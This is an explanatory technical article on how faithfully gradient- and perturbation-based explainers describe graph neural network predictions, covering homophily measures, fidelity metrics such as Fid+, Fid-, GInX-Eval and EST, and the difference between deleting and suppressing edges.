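# How faithful are gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of graph neural networks?

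## Graph neural networks, explanations and homophily

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs. A graph consists of a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node usually has a list of numbers called features. GNNs are used to sort research papers by topic from their text and citations, recommend friends in social networks and flag fraud in payment networks. Like other neural networks, they output predictions without reasons. A post-hoc explainer tries to supply the reason for one prediction of a trained model by scoring how much each feature, node or edge contributed to it. Gradient-based explainers compute these scores from derivatives of the model's output, while perturbation-based explainers change the input and measure how the output changes. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the trained model computes. Either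 method can produce a clear explanation that is unfaithful.

### Message passing

Cora is a citation network that appears in a large share of GNN papers. Its 2,708 nodes are research papers, its 5,278 edges are citations, and each paper has 1,433 features that record which words occur in it. Every paper belongs to one of seven topics. In node classification on Cora, the model predicts the topic of papers whose label it has not seen. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, so it first has to pool the representations of all the nodes into a single vector.

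Most GNNs work by message passing. Node $v$ starts with its features, $x_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and each layer updates this representation from those of its neighbours $N(v)$. Gong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on learning from graphs with heterophily*, write a layer in two steps, aggregate and then combine:

$$x_v^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(x_v^{(\ell-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big\{x_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

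After the last layer, the model turns the representation of $v$ into one probability per class. It applies the same learned weights to every node, so it can handle nodes with any number of neighbours.

Most of the work on explanations uses one or more of four architectures, or backbones. They differ in how they aggregate and in whether they apply separate weights to a node's own features. Below, $W$ is a learned weight matrix and $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function.

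- GCN (graph convolutional network) takes a degree-normalised average over the neighbours and the node itself: $\varphi\big(W \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} x_u / \sqrt{d_u d_v}\big)$, where $d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, counting one from $u$ to itself. The node's own features pass through the same $W$ as everyone else's.
- GAT (graph attention network) also averages over the neighbours and the node itself, but with weights $\alpha_{vu}$ that the model computes from the representations at both ends of the edge: $\varphi\big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu} W x_u\big)$.
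- GIN (graph isomorphism network) sums: $\mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\varepsilon)\,x_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} x_u\big)$, where the MLP is a small ordinary neural network. The node's own features get a separate scalar factor, $1+\varepsilon$, but no separate matrix.
- GraphSAGE, in its common form, averages the neighbours and keeps the node apart: $\varphi\big(W_1 x_v + W_2\, \mathrm{mean}_{u \in N(v)}\, x_u\big)$. With $W_1$ and $W_2$ the model can treat a word in the paper itself differently from the same word in the papers it cites.

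A model with $L$ layers passes messages at most $L$ hops. The computation graph of $v$ consists of the nodes and edges within that range that can affect the prediction at $v$, and explainers are normally restricted to this graph. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) defines it with a separate copy of each node for each layer and edges running only from one layer to the next. The same citation can then appear several times, once for every layer in which it carries a message to $v$. An explainer can therefore give an edge one score per layer, but most give it a single overall score.

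### Masks, faithfulness and plausibility

An explainer usually outputs a mask, which gives a score to each feature, node or edge. The scores are between 0 and 1 in a soft mask and exactly 0 or 1 in a hard mask. For a paper in Cora, a feature mask ranks words, a node mask ranks the papers around it, and an edge mask ranks citations. Applying a feature mask means multiplying the features by their scores. Applying an edge mask means giving each edge $(u,v)$ a weight $\omega_{uv}$, so that the edge has full effect at 1 and none at 0. Raw gradients can be negative or larger than 1, and users commonly rank them and keep the top few, which amounts to a hard mask.

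A very small model shows what these scores ought to reflect. Node $v$ has four neighbours, each with a single number as its feature: two red neighbours with $+1$ each, one blue neighbour with $-1$ and one gray neighbour with $0$. The model has one linear layer, which adds up the neighbours' values and ignores the value of $v$ itself. With edge weights written in, the sum is

$$z = \omega_1(+1) + \omega_2(+1) + \omega_3(-1) + \omega_4(0),$$

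and since all four edges are present, every weight is 1 and $z = 1$. This number is the logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability: $P(\text{red}) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. He and Mishne begin their theory from models of this form, because one can read the right answer straight off the formula. The two red edges push the prediction towards red, the blue edge pushes against it, and the gray edge does nothing.

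Trained models with several layers and thousands of weights do not allow such a reading. Judging an explanation by whether it looks sensible measures its plausibility, which is how well it matches the answer that a person, or the designer of the dataset, expects. Plausibility can differ greatly from faithfulness.

Chameleon is a widely used graph of 2,277 Wikipedia articles. Its edges are links between articles, its features record which nouns occur in each article, and its classes are five bands of monthly traffic. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* that 1,387 of the nodes are duplicates, with exactly the same traffic and neighbours as another node. Copies of the same article appear in both the training and test data, so a model can classify a test article by matching its links to those of a training copy. A GraphSAGE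 model classified about 75% of the duplicates correctly and 46% of the other nodes.

Most readers would accept an explainer that accounted for a busy article by highlighting a few nouns about a popular subject. An explainer that highlighted the links the article shares with its copies would look broken, yet it would be the faithful one for a model that has learned to match copies. (The accuracy gap is strong evidence that the model relies on the leak in general, but it does not show what happened on any single article.) The look of an explanation has also misled people outside graphs. He and Mishne point to earlier work on images, in which some popular explainers behaved much like detectors of outlines in the picture. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the model's predictions with and without the highlighted part of the input.

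### Three families of explainer

Olatunji and Funke (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, sort post-hoc explainers by how they obtain their scores.

Gradient methods differentiate the model's output with respect to the input. The simplest, Grad, uses the derivative for each feature as its score, and Grad-Input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value. When edges have weights, the edge gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the edge weight $\omega_{uv}$.

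Perturbation methods change the input and record how the prediction changes. Occlusion removes one edge at a time. GNNExplainer, probably the best-known explainer made for graphs, learns a soft mask over edges and features that preserves the original prediction. Zorro builds a hard mask over nodes and features step by step.

Surrogate methods fit a simple, readable model to a GNN's behaviour around one node and present that model as the explanation. GraphLIME is a surrogate method that selects features by fitting a sparse model to a node's neighbourhood.

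A finer classification by He and Mishne has five groups. It adds decomposition methods, which divide the output among the inputs, and search methods, which look through candidate subgraphs. The categories also overlap: GNNExplainer counts as a perturbation method, but it trains its mask by gradient descent, so it also depends on edge gradients.

Olatunji and Funke shorten GraphLIME to "GLIME", but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, use that name for a general framework that contains LIME and five other methods as special cases. LIME explains an image classifier by switching regions of the picture on and off at random and fitting a linear model to the resulting predictions. Tan and colleagues trace its instability to the tiny weights that most of those random samples receive, and they fix it by sampling closer to the original image. Their framework is set out for images and has no neighbourhoods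 or edges. Results about its stability are therefore not evidence about GraphLIME, although both methods are based on LIME.

### Homophily and how to measure it

Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Fraudsters mostly trade with people who are not fraudsters. The usual measure of this difference is the edge homophily ratio, which Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, define as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class:

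$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges } (u,v) \text{ with } y_u = y_v}{\text{number of edges}}$$

Here $y_u$ is the class of node $u$. A graph is homophilic if most of its edges join nodes of the same class, and heterophilic if most join nodes of different classes.

The ratio has a known flaw, which Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, set out with a simple case. If every node has exactly one neighbour from each of $C$ classes, the graph shows no preference at all, and yet $h = 1/C$: 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten. Unequal classes raise the chance level further. When $\bar p_k$ is the share of edge ends that belong to class $k$, wiring the same nodes at random gives $h \approx \sum_k \bar p_k^2$. Adjusted homophily subtracts this amount and rescales, so that random wiring scores about 0 and a perfectly homophilic graph scores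 1:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2}$$

Correcting for class size can change whether a graph counts as homophilous. A two-class graph named "questions", built from a question-and-answer site, has $h = 0.84$, higher than Cora. Its adjusted homophily is only 0.02, because one class is so large that random wiring would also give an $h$ of about 0.84.

The table gives $h$ for six datasets common in work on explanations, as listed in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra, 2026). The last two columns come from Platonov and colleagues, who do not give values for every graph.

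| Dataset | Nodes | Classes | $h$ | Adjusted homophily | Label informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 papers | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 papers | 6 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| PubMed | 19,717 papers | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Amazon-ratings | 24,492 products | 5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 articles | 5 | 0.23 | – | – |
| IMDB | 4,278 movies | 3 | 0.19 | – | – |

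Amazon-ratings is less heterophilic than its usual label suggests. Its edges join products that people often buy together, and its classes are based on average rating. *Beyond Fixed Features* (Maji, Gaur and Durai, 2026) reports $h = 0.380$ and an adjusted value of 0.141, which puts the chance level near 0.28. Linked products therefore share a rating class somewhat more often than chance, and the graph is heterophilic only in the sense that edges within a class are a minority.

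Platonov and colleagues define label informativeness as the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that is removed by knowing a neighbour's class. It can be high even when $h$ is low. In a dating network where nearly every edge joins a man and a woman, $h$ is close to 0, but one partner's gender almost determines the other's. On synthetic graphs, GraphSAGE's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with label informativeness but only 0.05 with adjusted homophily. A model can therefore use an edge between two classes, and an explainer that gives that edge a high score may well be right.

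How much a model gains from using a node's neighbours also depends on its architecture. Zhu and colleagues trained several architectures on synthetic versions of Cora in which they could set the homophily $h$. At $h = 0.7$, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE all reached 84 to 85% accuracy, against 72% for a plain neural network that ignores the edges. At $h = 0.1$, the plain network scored 75% and GraphSAGE 73%, while GCN fell to 37% and GAT to 33%. Zhu and colleagues attributed this drop to mixing a node's own features with those of unlike neighbours. On a later set of larger heterophilic graphs, however, Platonov and colleagues found that standard GNNs almost always beat models designed for heterophily, although keeping a node's own features separate still helped consistently. Two models trained on the same heterophilic graph may therefore rely on the edges to very different degrees, so a faithful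 explanation of one may not be faithful to the other.

"Heterophilic" is easy to confuse with "heterogeneous", which describes a graph with several types of node or edge. Zhu and colleagues note that homophily can be high or low both in heterogeneous graphs and in graphs with one type of node and edge. IMDB is an example of how the two ideas get mixed up. The version in *MAGNN* (2020) is heterogeneous, with 4,278 movies, 2,081 directors and 5,257 actors, and only the movies have a class (action, comedy or drama). The definition of $h$ does not apply until someone decides which movies count as linked, for instance those that share an actor. The IMDB graph of Sahoo and colleagues has 4,278 nodes, which matches the movies alone, and its $h$ of 0.19 is well below the one-third expected by chance with three equal classes. *Adaptive Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists an IMDB graph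 with 11,616 nodes, exactly the sum of the movies, directors and actors, and gives its homophily ratio as 0.59, which would make the same movie data homophilic.

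## How faithfulness is scored

Tests of faithfulness differ in which part of the input they alter, what they put in its place and how they measure the resulting change in the prediction. Below, $G$ is the input to one prediction (the computation graph of a node, or a whole graph in graph classification), $S$ is the part the explanation selects, and $G \setminus S$ is the rest. $f_y(G)$ is the model's predicted probability of class $y$.

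### Keeping the explanation and removing it

The most common measures are Fid+ and Fid-. In the form used by *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, both are differences of probabilities, averaged over $N$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_{y_i}(G_i) - f_{y_i}(G_i \setminus S_i)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_{y_i}(G_i) - f_{y_i}(S_i)\big]$$

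Fid+ measures whether the explanation is necessary to the prediction, which is the case if removing it lowers the probability a lot. If the probability drops little when only the explanation remains, the explanation is sufficient, and Fid- measures this. Researchers who study text classifiers call the same quantities comprehensiveness (Fid+) and sufficiency (Fid-).

In the small model from the previous section, with two red edges ($+1$ each), a blue one ($-1$) and a gray one ($0$), the full graph gives a probability of 0.731 for red. Keeping only the red edges gives $z = 2$ and a probability of 0.881, so Fid- is $0.731 - 0.881 = -0.150$. Removing them leaves $z = -1$ and 0.269, so Fid+ is $0.462$. (This model adds up its neighbours without dividing by their number, so deleting an edge and setting its weight to zero have the same effect. In most GNNs they do not.)

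| Selected edges | P(red) if kept alone | Fid- | P(red) if removed | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | 0.881 | −0.150 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| One red | 0.731 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Blue | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.881 | −0.150 |
| Gray | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.731 | 0 |
| All four | 0.731 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

Fid- is negative for the red edges because the blue edge is evidence against the prediction. Leaving it out makes the model more confident than it was on the full graph. The same can happen in any model where some of the neighbours are evidence against the predicted class.

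*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) and many other papers take the absolute value of each difference, which can change which explanation scores best. With signed scores, the pair of red edges has the best Fid- in the table, since lower is better. With absolute scores, the pair gets 0.150 and ranks below a single red edge, which scores a perfect 0 only because the other red edge and the blue edge cancel out. Absolute values also turn the blue edge's Fid+ of $-0.150$ into $0.150$, as if the model needed that edge to predict red. Signed scores suit a user who wants the evidence for a prediction, while absolute scores suit one who wants everything that affects it. However, averaging signed scores across many nodes can hide changes, because a rise of 0.15 and a fall of 0.15 average to zero.

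A coarser version compares predicted classes instead of probabilities. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) defines Fid- as the share of nodes whose predicted class changes when only the explanation remains, and Fid+ as the share whose class changes when the explanation is removed. On this version the red pair gets perfect scores, with a Fid- of 0 and a Fid+ of 1. The paper also gives a variant that uses the true label as its reference, for users who want to explain the data. The two variants differ when the model is wrong, and only the comparison with the model's own prediction tests faithfulness.

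To get one number from both scores, GraphFramEx uses a harmonic mean, which is low as soon as either part is low. With equal weights it is

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}^+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}{\mathrm{Fid}^+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}$$

This formula works for the class-based scores, which lie between 0 and 1. The 2022 survey also gives it alongside signed probabilities, but there $1-\mathrm{Fid}^-$ would be 1.150 for the red pair, and the result no longer has a clear scale.

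### Noise in place of the missing input

Fid- removes everything outside the explanation, usually by setting it to zero, but zeros are still an input to which the model responds. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a model that adds up the features around a node and predicts class 1 if the sum is at least zero. An explanation that selects nothing sets every feature to zero, so the sum is zero and any prediction of class 1 is preserved. The same problem occurred with a GIN trained on PubMed, where an empty explanation preserved the predicted class for half of the nodes tested.

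Their measure, RDT-Fidelity (after rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory), keeps the selected feature values, fills the rest with noise and counts how often the predicted class stays the same:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{\Phi(X) = \Phi\big(X \odot M + Z \odot (1-M)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

Here $X$ holds the features, $M$ is 1 for selected entries and 0 elsewhere, $\Phi$ returns the predicted class, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the noise $Z$ is a random choice from the values that the same feature has elsewhere in the dataset. Funke and colleagues estimate the expectation from 100 draws.

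Suppose the noise in the small model is $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and a tie counts as a changed prediction. Fixing both red neighbours then preserves the prediction in 8 of 9 cases (0.89), because only two draws of $-1$ can cancel them. Fixing one red neighbour preserves it in 17 of 27 cases (0.63), and fixing nothing in 31 of 81 (0.38). A single red edge had a perfect Fid- only because of what the rest of the graph happened to contain, so it often fails to preserve the prediction when the rest is noisy.

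RDT-Fidelity changes only features and leaves all edges in place. To score an explainer that outputs an edge mask, Funke and colleagues first convert the mask to a node mask by splitting each edge's score equally between its two nodes. A poor result for such an explainer may therefore partly reflect the conversion.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, measure the change over all classes at once. Their software library, GraphXAI, keeps the top-scoring part of the input (25% in their experiments) and computes

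$$\mathrm{GEF} = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f(G)\,\|\,f(S))}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when the two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, so GEF runs from 0 towards 1, and a high value means an unfaithful explanation. Since KL is never negative, GEF behaves like an absolute score. In the small model, GEF is 0.370 when the blue edge is kept, 0.105 for the gray edge and 0.079 for both red edges. The red edges drive the prediction but score only slightly better than the gray edge, which does nothing, because GEF rises when the model gains confidence as well as when it loses confidence.

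### Sparsity

An explanation that includes the whole input gets a perfect Fid-, RDT-Fidelity and GEF, because nothing is removed or changed. Its Fid+ is often high too, because removing the explanation leaves an empty graph, which tends to change the model's prediction. A fidelity score therefore means little without the size of the explanation.

The simplest measure of an explanation's size is the share of edges, nodes or features that a hard mask selects. Soft masks give some weight to almost everything, so Funke and colleagues use entropy instead. They rescale the mask values to sum to one, $p_j = m_j / \sum_k m_k$, and compute $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. A hard mask with $k$ selected entries has $H = \log k$, and a mask that weights all $n$ entries equally has the maximum, $\log n$. For Cora's 1,433 features, the maximum is 7.27. Funke and colleagues measured the same average for GNNExplainer's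 feature masks, which means the masks gave nearly equal weight to every word.

Most comparisons avoid the trade-off between size and fidelity by fixing the size. GraphFramEx keeps the top 10 edges regardless of graph size, on the grounds that people can take in only a limited number, while GraphXAI keeps a fixed percentage. Both choices are arbitrary, and an explainer that does well at 10 edges may do badly at 30.

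There is also a theoretical reason to consider an explanation's size when scoring its faithfulness. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call an explanation strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the input affects the output and every change to the explanation does. They prove that for an injective GNN, meaning one that never gives two different neighbourhoods the same representation, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire $L$-hop neighbourhood for a node's prediction and the entire graph for graph classification. This explanation is useless because it is the same whatever weights the model has learned. A useful explanation has to give up some faithfulness to be small.

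Fid+ also does not penalise padding an explanation with irrelevant edges. Adding the gray edge to the red pair leaves both of its scores unchanged. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in general, Fid+ does not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains, because it deletes the whole explanation at once. Their alternative randomly deletes a fixed number of edges from the explanation, set by the average graph size in the dataset. More padding makes those deletions less likely to hit an edge that matters. On GSAT, a GNN that outputs its own explanations, the new score fell from 54 to 34 as the explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, while a version of Fid+ that deletes a random share of the explanation rose from 18 to 21.

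### Distribution shift

All of these measures run the model on inputs that may be unlike its training data. MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, and the standard explanation for a positive label is a nitro group, NO₂. Zheng and colleagues point out that this group has two edges, far fewer than any whole molecule. A low probability for the group on its own could mean that the model does not rely on it, but it could equally mean that the model's output is not meaningful for a two-edge graph. The small model does not have this problem, because its formula is equally meaningful for any set of edges.

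Amara and colleagues looked for the effect inside a GIN trained on MUTAG. They found that its representations of fragments cut from toxic molecules lay closer to those of whole non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. They also scored artificial explainers with known quality. On a dataset built from images of handwritten digits, an explainer that ranked the edges in exactly the wrong order got the best faithfulness score of all. On a synthetic dataset, random scores won. (These results compare the explainers with a known correct answer for the data, so they show a fault in the measure only if the model had learned that answer.)

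GInX-Eval responds by adapting the model to the reduced graphs. It builds on ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure from image classification, and works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the training and test sets, and rank the edges of each graph by score.
2. Delete the top fraction $t$ of the ranked edges from every graph.
3. Fine-tune the trained model on the reduced training graphs.
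4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is $1 - \text{accuracy}$, so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information which the model could not recover from the rest.
5. Repeat for $t = 0.1, 0.2$ and so on.

To check the procedure, Amara and colleagues made 2,000 graphs of about 100 nodes, each containing small patterns, shaped like houses or grids, that determine the graph's class. The patterns account for about 6.5% of the edges. With fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply when the top 10% of edges under the correct ranking were deleted. It did not fall when edges were deleted in the reverse order, and under a random ranking it began to fall only after 20% of edges were deleted. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three rankings, even when the deleted edges were irrelevant. This is good evidence that distribution shift distorts the ordinary scores,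 at least on this dataset.

Each explainer needs about ten rounds of fine-tuning. One round took between 24 and 291 seconds on the small datasets Amara and colleagues used, and they recommend the procedure for validating other measures, not for routine use. It also doesn't reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones on real data. On every dataset but one, deleting random edges did about as much damage as deleting the correct ones, and on MUTAG the model still reached 85% accuracy with half the edges deleted at random.

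A deeper problem is that the fine-tuned model is no longer the model the user wanted to explain. If the original relied on one pattern and the data contain another that is just as informative, fine-tuning will teach the model to use the second, so accuracy will not drop and a faithful explanation will look worthless. The deletions can also reveal the class. If an explainer cuts edges from one region in toxic molecules and from another in harmless ones, a fine-tuned model can infer the class from where edges are missing. Critics of ROAR raised this point about images, and it applies to GInX-Eval for the same reason.

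Robust Fidelity, the proposal of Zheng and colleagues, leaves the model alone and makes smaller changes to the graph. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ keep each edge of a graph with probability $\alpha$. The new scores remove a random part of the explanation, or keep the explanation together with a random part of the rest:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(S \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

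Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid-. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph never changes and every explanation scores zero. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and average over 50 random samples, so each score takes 50 runs of the model instead of one. The scores also move closer to zero. For the red pair in the small model, Fid+ goes from 0.462 to 0.046 and Fid- from $-0.150$ to $-0.015$. With a two-edge explanation such as NO₂, four samples in five leave the graph unchanged.

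They tested the scores on four datasets where the correct explanation is known. Three were synthetic, with a planted pattern that determines the label, and the fourth was MUTAG, where the nitro group is treated as the correct explanation. They deleted some edges from the correct explanation and added others, then checked whether the score got steadily worse as the explanation moved further from the correct one. A perfect Fid+ would have a rank correlation of $-1$ with that distance. For a GCN, the correlations for ordinary Fid+ were $0.23$, $0.10$, $-0.92$ and $-0.19$ on the four datasets. For the robust version, they were $-0.99$ or $-1.00$ on all of them.

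The one exception was a GIN on the Tree-Grid dataset, where both versions of Fid+ had a correlation of $+1.00$, so worse explanations consistently got better scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the GIN generalised poorly on this task. If so, the model may never have learned the planted grid, and the fidelity scores may have measured faithfulness more accurately than comparison with the grid did.

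F-Fidelity combines both ideas. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) argue in *F-Fidelity* that Robust Fidelity still has two weaknesses. Some models react unpredictably even to small changes, and removing a fixed fraction of a very large explanation is still a large change. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the model once on training inputs with random elements deleted, up to a share $\beta$ of each input. During evaluation, they remove random parts of the explanation or of the rest, as in Robust Fidelity, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the input. If the input has $n$ elements and the explanation has $s$, they remove at most a fraction $\beta n / s$ of the explanation or $\beta n/(n-s)$ of the rest.

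Because the deletions in training are random, they do not depend on any explainer and cannot leak the class. One fine-tuned copy can score every explainer in a comparison, so the method needs much less computation than GInX-Eval. It still requires training data and a model that the user can train further, and the score still describes the copy, not the original. To test the method, the researchers degraded an explainer step by step with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking more reliably than earlier measures on images, time series and text. Ordinary fidelity sometimes rated a completely random explainer above one that matched the known answer. Results on images are weaker evidence about graphs, where losing one edge can cut off a whole branch.

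### Why the measures are not interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues show that most of these scores follow one template. Each score is the average distance $d$ between the model's outputs on $G$ and on altered graphs $G'$ drawn from some distribution. In sufficiency measures, $G'$ keeps the explanation, while in necessity measures it keeps everything else. Fid- deletes everything outside the explanation, Robust Fidelity deletes only some of it, and GraphXAI's score zeroes features and uses KL divergence as the distance.

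Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, two distributions of altered inputs can put an explanation's scores at opposite ends of the scale. An explanation might be perfectly sufficient when the test deletes edges but entirely insufficient when it swaps in the surroundings of another graph. They conclude that interpreting a faithfulness score requires knowing how the tester altered the input, and warn that a bank required to explain its loan decisions could pick whichever alteration gives its explanations the best scores.

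Their experiment shows the effect on a smaller scale. They compared three GNNs that output their own explanations (LECI, GSAT and CIGA) on a synthetic dataset. When the alterations included swapping in parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When they only deleted random edges, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the change in ranking is suggestive at best. The proof is stronger evidence, but it shows only that large disagreements can occur, not how common they are.

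### Good scores for unrelated explanations

Researchers usually validate a faithfulness measure by checking that it ranks damaged explanations below intact ones. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested measures more directly in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them*. They built explanations they knew were unrelated to the model's reasoning and counted how many each measure detected.

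One study used self-explainable GNNs, which have two parts trained together. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph, which also serves as the explanation. The study's simplest dataset, RBGV, has graphs of red and blue nodes, and the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node with no edges, and because these two nodes are always present, they can't be used to predict the label.

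The extractor can nevertheless use the green and violet nodes to encode the class. It counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which colour stands for which class. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that decide the outcome. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five existing architectures such a solution achieves the best possible loss, so minimising the loss does not rule it out.

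They then trained three architectures to do this on purpose, adding a term to the loss that rewarded the extractor for selecting irrelevant nodes. They used RBGV, MUTAG, MNISTsp (digit images turned into graphs) and SST2P (sentences). The chosen nodes were background pixels in MNISTsp and punctuation marks in SST2P. In 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, the extractor matched the intended explanation with an F1 score of at least 92%, and the models were about as accurate as normally trained ones or better.

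A sufficiency measure tries up to 50 alterations and rejects an explanation if any of them changes the predicted class. A necessity measure rejects an explanation if any alteration leaves the class unchanged. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each measure rejected, as a range over the three architectures. Every explanation here should have been rejected. "Swap" is the sufficiency measure that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph.

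| Dataset | Fid- | Fid+ | Robust Fid- | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 | 48–49 |
| MNISTsp | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 | 94–97 |
| SST2P | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 | 49–62 |

The older measures worked in some cases. Swapping detected 99% of the bad explanations on two datasets and almost none on the other two, so a measure that works on one dataset may not work on another. In RBGV, for example, the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour and not on the edges. Deleting edges therefore rarely changes the prediction, and Robust Fid-, which only deletes edges, passed about 90% or more of the explanations. Fid- can fail for a different reason, because if only the green node remains, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same.

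EST (extension sufficiency test), the measure that Azzolin and colleagues propose, tries many graphs between the explanation and the full input and reports the worst case:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

There are too many such graphs to try them all, so in practice EST samples up to a budget. Raising the budget increased its rejection rate to about 65%, whereas other measures did not improve or levelled off at around 17%. Because EST looks for the worst case, one strange graph among the samples can make it reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider missing a deceptive explanation worse. EST also does not penalise explanations for including unnecessary parts of the graph. On SST2P, a normally trained GSAT selected the entire graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of its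 explanations.

Coded explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation. When the settings favoured small explanations, normally trained models on RBGV sometimes selected the green and violet nodes, and EST rejected 59% to 87% of their explanations.

The code cannot arise in the same way with a post-hoc explainer. It requires a classifier that takes the explanation as input and an extractor that learns to produce explanations for that classifier, whereas GNNExplainer or a gradient method scores the inputs of a finished model that was trained without the explanations. The gaps in the measures still apply to post-hoc explainers, because they depend on how the test alters the input. If a GNN relies mainly on node features, a test that only deletes edges can pass almost any explanation of it. If a model gives the predicted class to a nearly empty graph, Fid- will pass an irrelevant explanation,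 just as it passed the empty explanations in Funke and colleagues' work.

The idea behind EST also works for a fixed model. In the small example, with the absolute change in probability as the distance, the worst case is 0.150 for both red edges, 0.231 for one red edge (when the blue edge returns without the other red one), and 0.462 for the gray edge. EST therefore ranks the red pair first, whereas absolute Fid- ranks the single red edge first.

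## What it means to remove an edge

In the small model with red, blue and gray neighbours, the logit is a sum, so deleting an edge and setting its message to zero have the same effect. If the model instead averages its neighbours' values, which are still $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $0$, the logit is 0.25. Deleting the gray edge leaves three neighbours and raises the mean to 0.333. Keeping the edge but setting its message to zero leaves the mean at 0.25, because the message was already zero.

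Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, treat these as two different interventions. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the set of edges, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression zeroes the message on the edge and leaves degrees and attention weights as they were. In the averaging model, the two disagree unless the values of the remaining neighbours add up to zero:

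| Removed edges | Mean after deletion | Mean after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| Blue | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| One red | 0 | 0 |
| Both red | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| All but one red | 1 | 0.25 |
| All but both red | 1 | 0.5 |

Under suppression, keeping a single red edge reproduces the original logit exactly and gives a perfect Fid-. Under deletion, keeping the same edge raises the logit to 1, and adding the second red edge makes no difference. The gray neighbour dilutes the red majority even though it carries no evidence about colour, and only deletion measures that dilution.

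### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues write a layer as an aggregate of messages with coefficients:

$$x_v^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\Big(x_v^{(\ell)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_{(u,v)\in E}\big[\,c_{uv}(E)\; m_{uv}\,\big]\Big)$$

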